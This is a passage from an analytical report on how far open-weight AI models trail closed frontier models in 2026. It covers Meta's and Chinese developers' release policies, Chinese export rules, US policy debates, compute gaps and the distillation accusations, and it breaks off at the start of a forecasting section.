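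Zuckerberg's essay praises openness but is compatible with this policy. He mainly wants everyone to be able to use advanced AI, which Meta can provide through a free service while keeping the weights closed. His warning about developers who keep powerful models for themselves is about models the public cannot use at all. He also calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. Publishing a flagship's weights immediately would give that advantage away. Meta waited about ten weeks before publishing the weights of version 1.2, though one release does not establish a rule.

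The second reading therefore better describes what Meta has done since April 2026. But Meta's open weights won't necessarily always be far behind. If a company near the frontier published each model's weights ten weeks late, its open weights would trail the frontier by little more than ten weeks, which is close to the best Chinese results. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks, so Meta may now be near enough to the frontier to achieve a lag that short.

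Meta has not promised to open Muse Wonder, and the safety case for releasing it would be harder to make than for Muse Spark Open. A more capable model could do more damage if misused, and users who have the weights can remove its safety training. Once Meta has a better model to sell, it will have less commercial reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. If it still withholds the weights then, safety concerns will be a more likely explanation, and Muse Spark Open may be near the limit of what Meta is willing to publish.

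## Checking who still releases strong weights: Chinese companies and the governments around them

Meta's hesitation matters less than it would have in 2024, because the strongest open weights now come from China. Every open-weight model that led the ECI between July 2025 and May 2026 came from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the best releases since have come from Moonshot and Z.ai.

Most accounts say DeepSeek took the open-weight lead from Meta with R1 in January 2025. On the ECI, it did so a month earlier with DeepSeek-V3, which scored above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R1 got far more attention because it was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only weeks before. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success surprised people abroad, and probably many officials in Beijing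 too, who had assumed a much wider gap between Chinese and American AI. Meta responded with Llama 4, which did not regain the lead.

### What the companies gain by publishing

Many foreign banks, hospitals and government offices will not send their data to a server in China, which is a problem for Chinese companies selling AI abroad but not for OpenAI. Open weights let these customers use Chinese models without sending their data there.

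The result shows up in usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. By Mozilla's count, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests there on 3 August 2026, ending Google's 51-week lead. Eight of the ten most heavily used models that month were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. These figures overstate the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often choose by price, and because the figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. But they do show that many developers outside China build on Chinese models.

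Publishing weights also helps companies raise money and recruit. Webster points out that other Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's fame in 2025 that an open release could help them attract investors and talented staff. Alibaba may benefit more directly, since developers who start with a free Qwen model might later rent computers from Chinese cloud companies.

Webster also mentions the shortage of chips, which makes it hard for a Chinese company to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot said demand was pushing its processors to the limit, according to a headline linked in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Once the weights are public, hosting companies can serve some of those users on their own chips, but Moonshot then loses part of the income unless its licence requires the hosts to pay. Each company's release policy depends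 largely on how much it needs that income.

### Four companies and their terms

| Company | Is the flagship open-weight? | Delay before the weights came out | Licence | Main income from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not reliably: Qwen3-Max and later Max and Plus versions stayed closed | No regular pattern | Apache 2.0 for many of the open Qwen models | Cloud computing, including access to closed models |
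| DeepSeek | Yes (V4 Pro, April 2026) | None | MIT | API access |
| Moonshot | Yes (Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026) | 12 days | Moonshot's own | Subscriptions and API access |
| Z.ai | Yes (GLM-5.3, August 2026) | Two weeks | MIT | API access, subscriptions and installations for businesses |

**Alibaba** has the least consistent policy. In July 2025 it published Qwen3-235B Thinking, which then led the open-weight models for four months. That September it launched a larger model, Qwen3-Max, but did not release its weights. This resembles Google's division between Gemma and Gemini, except that Alibaba's open models have come much closer to its best. Alibaba still releases the weights of some large models, including Qwen3.8, which was among the Chinese open-weight models that beat Muse Spark Open in Meta's October comparison. A Qwen model's version number therefore doesn't show whether it is open,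 and anyone using one to estimate the lag should check that the weights of that exact model are available.

**DeepSeek** is the most permissive of the four. It published R1 and V4 Pro under the MIT licence at launch, so any hosting company may sell access to them without asking permission or paying DeepSeek. In October it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently, which makes hosting cheaper for its competitors too.

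That generosity limits what DeepSeek can charge. On 16 August it raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in list price by an open-weight developer. On 9 September it cut prices by up to 60%, according to a headline in Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete open-source release and overseas licensing* (2026). If the full cut applied to output, the new prices were between 8% below and 84% above those before the August rise. Competition from other hosts would explain the cut, though DeepSeek may have found that it had raised prices too far. Its service seems to earn well. Accounts that DeepSeek disclosed in October show revenue of $38 an hour per processor, according to another Yicai headline.

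**Moonshot** publishes its flagship but protects its income more carefully. It launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, at least a week before its promised date for releasing the weights, and K3.1 Pro 12 days before. Until the weights were out, every customer had to go through Moonshot. Once they are out, large hosting companies still need a separate agreement with it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists a licence written for that model alone. The original Kimi K2, from July 2025, came with a lightly modified MIT licence under which only the largest commercial products had to display the model's name.

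Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut back the training data on hacking before the release. This is a stronger measure than training a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge. A determined user with good data could still restore much of it. If other developers do the same, open-weight models could fall further behind on hacking while keeping pace on everything else, and a general index would not show it.

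**Z.ai** uses the MIT licence, like DeepSeek. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The delay did the company little harm and did not remove that ability. But it shows that Z.ai will delay a release for safety reasons, and the company could use the same reasoning to hold back a stronger model for longer.

Low prices put pressure on all of them. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers competing aggressively on price even as their models grow larger and so more expensive to train and run.

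### Beijing's position before October

The Chinese government could stop these releases if it wanted to. Webster infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, but they may judge the next model differently.

In early July 2026, the Chinese authorities seemed to be considering a change that might limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes meetings on the subject between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the Ministry of Commerce led the talks and that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future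 models inside China. The talks covered both open and closed models. Analysts quoted in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, warned that regulation might soon change.

On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster thinks the observers who took this as a decision in favor of open weights read too much into one line. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a Chinese government plan from 2017, before modern language models existed, and in the next of his four points, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese policy has long required both development and security, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

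Webster then considers what might make Beijing choose security. He thinks open models are unlikely to help dissidents get around censorship, though this is a common guess. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify identity and monitor what users write, and a better model does not change that. The strongest models also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and have some political restrictions trained into their weights.

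Webster takes the danger of cyberattacks on China more seriously, but in August he thought it was not yet enough to make the government act. In American and British tests, the best Chinese models had performed well below the closed ones. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 three days before his article appeared, and released its weights two weeks later. By mid-October the government had proposed controls on AI hacking tools, which is at least consistent with Webster's guess about what would prompt it to act.

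### The October export rules

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 items to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer any listed technology abroad.

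How the draft treats a model depends on how it leaves the country. Xie and Huang's *Commerce ministry explains the revised export catalogue* (2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, sets out the main cases:

- Foreign customers may use a model through an API, a website or an app. This does not count as exporting it.
- A company that publishes restricted AI technology as open source gets an automatic licence, which the ministry says will come through almost as soon as the company files.
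- A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is exporting technology and needs a licence. Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad may qualify for an automatic one.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the rules.

The second and fourth cases favor open weights. A company needs permission once, before release, and the permission is supposed to be a formality. The rules could even make an open release simpler than a private deal. DeepSeek needs no agreements with large foreign hosting companies, but Moonshot has them, and they look like licences to use Chinese technology abroad, one of the kinds of transfer that the interim rules require companies to register.

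But the automatic licence is for restricted technologies, and the draft also has a list of prohibited technologies, for which no licence is available. The prohibited list includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. A general-purpose model that happens to be very good at writing attack programs would be difficult to classify. If officials decided that it contained prohibited technology, the draft's provisions for open source would not help.

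The proposed controls would not affect GLM-5.3, since its weights were already available. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the two developments together. The timing is awkward for Beijing, which proposed to control the export of AI hacking tools when anyone could already download a capable one made in China. Z.ai's next strong model will be a better test of the rules. Moonshot's decision to cut K3.1 Pro's hacking data would fit the proposed rules, but the draft is unlikely to have caused that decision, because the model launched only a week after the draft appeared. Moonshot may have known about the rules in advance, or had its own worries about misuse.

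So far the rules have added only a few days of paperwork for open-weight developers, which is negligible compared with a lag of several months. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered both recent models and ones it had yet to release, according to Yicai's *MiniMax completes export registration for recent and upcoming models* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule on 4 November.

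*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control how its AI spreads rather than stop it. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that the government is making clear it could shut off the supply. That seems right. Developers must now go through an official procedure before they publish, and officials could make it slower or stricter for selected models without banning open weights in general.

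### The debate in Washington

The American debate is about the use of Chinese models rather than their supply. The US government can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, but it can make it harder for Americans to use them.

Kimi K3's release in July made the question more urgent for officials, who were worried about Chinese companies' growing influence and about cheap models that attracted American businesses. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, citing Axios, reports that the administration was considering security warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchasing, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled technology.

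The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a listed company, though that article says a listing would effectively block American access to the companies' technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its Chinese name Zhipu, and American developers have continued to use GLM. A listing can still deter cautious corporate lawyers and make business dealings with the company risky, but it does not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

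In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert argues that outright bans on open models are impossible to implement. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving one to the world, so if the US banned open models above a certain amount of training compute, another country would eventually train and publish one. The model would still reach the American market, with less oversight. His argument is strongest against the idea that a national ban could keep a capability from criminals. A ban could still keep Chinese models out of American companies' products, which seems to be what many officials want.

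In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are public if governments apply them at the right points. Hosting companies are one plausible point, since most users of large models such as K3.1 Pro rent access to them, and governments can regulate the hosts. Regulating them would be less effective against the risks from smaller models, or from an attacker who can pay for a private cluster.

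Mozilla's September report, which favors open models, says that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) similarly reports that, as of 15 October, the government had not used the Entity List to punish Chinese developers for alleged distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. It describes narrower responses instead: procurement bans, support for American open-weight models, and technical measures by companies such as Anthropic to make their models harder to copy.

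The position may have hardened soon afterwards. On 21 October, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a protest from China's commerce ministry. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later, and people outside China could download them.

An effective American ban would therefore lengthen the lag for law-abiding American companies. They would have to rely on the best permitted model, which at the start of December was Amazon's Ergo, almost twice as far behind the frontier as K3.1 Pro. The lag would stay the same for everyone else, including anyone willing to break the ban, so K3.1 Pro's lag is the one to use when estimating how long a dangerous capability will stay out of attackers' reach.

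### How firm the commitments are

None of the four Chinese companies is bound to publish its next model, though what they have already published will stay in circulation.

DeepSeek's open-release policy looks firmest. It has released its models immediately under the MIT licence from R1 to V4 Pro, even as it became famous enough to charge more for closed models, and it registered for open release within days of the new export rules. Moonshot still opens its best model, but the terms are tighter than in 2025 and the model contains less knowledge of hacking. Z.ai has kept its permissive licence but become less strict about when it releases weights. Alibaba stopped routinely opening its flagships when it kept Qwen3-Max closed, so an open Max model would now be a surprise.

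Financial pressure may change these policies before government action does. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties before their competitors, perhaps as early as late 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) links to a story about the company's planned stock-market listing. A listing would raise money for training, but the new shareholders may question why Moonshot gives away its most valuable product. However, the open releases are a large part of why investors know about the company.

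A struggling company could still publish its weights but sell access for longer first, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release includes 12 days when it was available only from Moonshot. If Moonshot had waited ten weeks, as Meta did, the lag would have been 122 days, with no change in the model or in either country's laws.

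## What holds the lag in place: computing power, copying and shared methods

Waiting 12 days or ten weeks to publish a model's weights adds to the lag, but most of the lag is the time it takes to build an equally good model. That time has stayed within a limited range for years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open-weight and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months.

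The closed companies have far more money and computing power, which should widen the lag, but their competitors can copy what works without paying for the failures. So far these two advantages have roughly cancelled out, which has kept the lag stable.

### Computing power and the revenue behind it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token of training text. A developer can therefore use more compute by building a larger model or training it on more text, and both usually improve the model.

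In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap is similar for single training runs. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, against a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not final training runs. A company with ten times the compute can try more ideas and test them on models closer in size to the final one. Size matters because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Other ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save more compute as models grow.

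More compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, more than seven times the figure for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scores 147 on the ECI, three points below GPT-5. The compute estimate for Grok 4, like the one for GPT-5, is speculative.

Revenue pays for the larger training runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, when it made its programming agent, Claude Code, generally available. An open-weight developer with an equally good model would earn less from it, because other hosts can sell access to the same weights.

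Customers also supply data. Their requests show which tasks people will pay for, and their corrections show where a model fails. But in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) is surprised by how little the closed companies' advantages in compute, purchased data and user data have helped them. He wonders whether this is because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. If so, each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and a tenfold advantage in compute produces a modest lead.

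### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese chip-makers are still behind. Epoch thinks the compute gap has probably not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and may widen, because American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

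Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting chips through cloud services or buying smuggled ones. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

Anthropic, which supports the export controls, disputes that a lag of a few months means they have failed. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extraction on this scale also requires advanced chips. The argument is hard to test, because its supporters can attribute any fast Chinese progress to copying.

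American open-weight developers are a better check, since the controls do not restrict what they can buy. When Amazon released Ergo, it was almost twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese open-weight model, so access to chips is not enough. But Ergo came from a new team, and Amazon may have spent much less on it than OpenAI spends on a flagship, so the comparison doesn't show that the controls have no effect.

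### Using unreleased models for research

A closed company can also use its strongest models in its own research before competitors have access to them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents handled much of that work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help.

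More experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress. In April, Epoch described the gains from using AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, though it expected that to change within a few years.

Followers get some of the same help from models already on sale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and to research model designs. The closed companies' advantage is therefore only the difference between their internal models and the best model their competitors can use. It grows if they keep their strongest models to themselves for longer.

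### Published methods and moving staff

Once one company shows that something works, others know it is worth trying. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's version scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the original.

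Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several companies released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, most of the delay at other companies came from a lack of compute or experience rather than secrecy.

Companies publish much of the knowledge, so others don't have to reverse engineer it. DeepSeek has described methods such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power, and anyone can use them. Lambert thinks Chinese companies benefit greatly from building openly on one another's work. He says researchers in Silicon Valley trade technical secrets with friends after work.

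Epoch doubts that any of this favors the followers much. Closed companies read the same papers and can study open-weight models in detail. Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge in both directions, and the richer companies can pay more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Epoch points out that a follower who understood a new closed model on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. The delay is shorter if the follower reuses a base model and improves only the later training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Distillation speeds up this later training in particular, because it supplies examples to train on.

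### How distillation works

In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, provides training material for another model, the student. With access to the teacher only through an API, the usual procedure is:

1. Collect a large set of tasks, such as programming problems or requests from real users.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, ideally with the steps that led to them.
3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
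4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers itself.

Strictly speaking, the term refers to a richer method that requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the next word in an answer a 60% chance of being "loop" and a 30% chance of being "index". A student trained on both figures learns that "index" was also reasonable, while one trained only on the finished text learns about a single word and needs more examples to learn the same thing.

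Most AI companies distill their own models, as OpenAI does with its "mini" models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

The teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards for another model. The student makes its own attempts and learns from the grades. Teachers can also write new practice tasks, which are expensive to buy.

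### Why some skills transfer better than others

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models and tested the results. Epoch compares the scores:

| Model | Active weights | MATH (easier mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
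| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of it on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives about 25%, its margin over guessing was less than a fifth of R1's. A student can learn a way of working through a problem from examples and reuse it on similar problems, but each fact has to be in the examples or already in the student, and a small model has less room for facts. Epoch notes that OpenAI's mini models also tend to do worse when a task depends on recalling knowledge.

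Size is less of a limit for the leading open-weight models. thezvi puts Kimi K3 at the upper end of the possible sizes for Claude Opus, and thinks that size explains many of the model's gains.

Long tasks are probably also harder to copy because the saved answers mostly show what the teacher did when things went well. A student that makes a mistake the teacher would not have made ends up in a situation its examples never covered. It has to learn to recover by trying tasks itself, which is why Epoch and Lambert both think followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning. This would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on long attacks than on short hacking tasks.

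Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. General reasoning ability transfers and helps with nearly everything, but the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Distillation can therefore improve a model's hacking skill even though closed models refuse many of the relevant requests.

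Microsoft AI (2026) gives a different reason for avoiding distillation in its MAI-Thinking-1 model. It accepts that a model gains abilities faster by copying them, but says the copied abilities make the model harder to steer.

How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one of the methods behind it, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. GPT-5 mini may have several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes from such scattered evidence that distillation can reduce compute several-fold for a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow range.

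### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese developers have used fraudulent or disguised accounts to distill their models on a large scale. The last column of this table converts the reported numbers of exchanges into amounts of text, using a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch takes from Lambert.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported scale | Approximate tokens |
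|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | 1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | 34 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | 130 billion |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (for May to July) | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges | 1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (for May to July) | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges | 230 billion |
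| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests | 0.16 billion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into the Qwen models, and Lambert thinks 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model's later training. By that standard, the February figure for DeepSeek is too small to matter, but the figures for Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot's summer campaign are large enough, even if the developers could use only part of the text.

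OpenAI's figure comes from *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026), which reports that the requests came from 4,000 accounts. The figure covers only requests meant to extract the models' hidden reasoning, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's totals. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

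Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In another case, Anthropic says, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If that is right, Moonshot was collecting a strong model's answers to real customers' requests, a combination that public data cannot provide.

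Trailing developers can distill only the models they can access, so withholding a model from the public delays copying as well as misuse. Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the public and has seen no attempts to distill either.

### The replies and the case that copying is overrated

None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo either, according to The News International.

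In July, the Chinese government rejected the American claims about Kimi K3 and insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, three US security agencies warned about distillation. China's commerce ministry answered that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

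Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, but it objects to false accounts and to the use of its model without permission. People disagree about where standard practice ends and theft begins, and an article in Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own copyright settlement.

Outsiders cannot easily check who was behind the accounts, because the accusers hold the evidence in private records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic also gain commercially if customers and governments distrust cheap Chinese models. Still, Anthropic gave a detailed account. It says it matched data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that some of its industry partners saw the same actors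 on their own platforms.

Whether Moonshot copied is a separate question from how much copying helped. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who said that evidence of distillation was lacking, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", and that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little.

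Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. But Moonshot launched K3 within six weeks of Fable 5's public release, which is hardly enough time to plan and train the base of such a large model. Most of the work of building K3 must therefore have started before Fable was available. Fable's answers could still have improved K3's later training, and older Claude models could have contributed earlier.

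### A worked example: GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Epoch's compute estimates allow a rough test of how much followers save. GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 9.7 × 10^24, or 6.8 times less. CAISI found the two models similar in capability, and they came out eight and a half months apart. If efficiency improved steadily between the two releases, the annual rate would be

6.8^(12/8.5) ≈ 15

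so the compute needed for a given capability would be falling by a factor of 15 a year.

That is much faster than usual estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the compute needed by language models was halving about every eight months (a 2.8-fold reduction a year), with a plausible range of five to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). A 6.8-fold saving would take 22 months at the central rate and 14 months even at the fastest.

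Errors in the compute figures could explain much of the excess. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. If the true figure is half as large, the annual rate falls from 15 to under 6, near the top of the older range, and if it is twice as large, the rate rises to 40. Progress may also have sped up since the older study, which covered models only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the whole difference in compute between two models as if it had arisen between their release dates. In another pair from Epoch's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and the updated DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) both score 142 on the ECI. Epoch estimates 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, an 8.3-fold difference between models released 93 days apart. The same formula gives an absurd rate of about 4,000-fold a year, because DeepSeek was already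 using much less compute than Anthropic for a similar result.

It makes more sense to split the 6.8-fold saving into general progress and a one-off factor. At the central rate, general progress over eight and a half months accounts for a factor of 2.1, which leaves a one-off factor of about 3.3. At the fastest plausible rate of progress, the one-off factor falls to 2.1.

Distillation could account for some of this, and the size is consistent with Epoch's "several-fold". The figure for V4 Pro excludes the compute used to train any teacher model it learned from. Other factors could also contribute. DeepSeek has had more reason than OpenAI to save compute, and it could learn from published work which experiments to skip. A model can do better on tests by reasoning for longer, which uses compute when the model is run and is not counted in the training figure.

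OpenAI has also found more efficient ways to reach this level. Its small GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 148.7 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150, though OpenAI has not said how much compute it used. Any experienced developer may therefore have been able to achieve part of V4 Pro's saving by then.

If the one-off factor is real, it shortens the lag considerably. Without it, a developer with V4 Pro's compute would have needed 14 to 22 months to match GPT-5, instead of the eight and a half months it took.

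### Where Epoch and Lambert disagree

Epoch and Lambert both expect open-weight models to stay behind. In February, Lambert put the lag at about six months and thought it would most likely remain between six and nine months. Their explanations differ in three ways.

Epoch considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, so its forecast depends on whether the compute gap grows. Lambert stresses how little the closed companies have gained from their greater resources, and doesn't expect the lag to follow spending closely.

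Epoch finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up, but thinks it probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Lambert also credits distillation with much of the progress in catching up, but thinks it matters less now that models learn more from their own attempts. Anthropic's reports weaken his point somewhat, because they describe developers using Claude to grade answers and create tasks for that kind of training.

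Epoch concludes that rich and poor companies both gain when knowledge passes between them. Lambert thinks that if Chinese companies made a breakthrough by learning from one another, American companies could do little to compete. American companies can also read the published results, so the Chinese companies' advantage is mainly that they exchange ideas informally and agree on common methods sooner.

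The disagreement about compute is smaller than it looks if performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold difference in compute explains the whole score gap of about eight ECI points, each doubling of compute adds 2.4 points. An increase in the closed companies' advantage from tenfold to twentyfold would then widen the gap by 2.4 points, adding about two and a half months to the lag at the frontier's recent pace of roughly a point a month. Compute could therefore be the main cause of the lag, as Epoch argues, even if large changes in spending would move it only slowly.

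Lambert's and Epoch's accounts are harder to reconcile if closed companies keep their lead in compute but stop finding new kinds of work for models to do. Lambert argues that open-weight models are perpetually catching up because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that stopped, open-weight models would catch up on most of what people pay for. On Epoch's account, the company with ten times the compute would still have the better model.

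## Forecasting the lag

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, forecast in *Prediction* that the lag would end around 3 December 2026. Dborin calculated for each month how much earlier closed models had reached the level of the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the forecast extends a straight line through the monthly values to zero.

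On 3 December, that day's cryptography news prompted Raschka to make his own count. He found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same publisher's Intelligence Index.

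Dborin had not taken the date very seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period.

### Why the line failed

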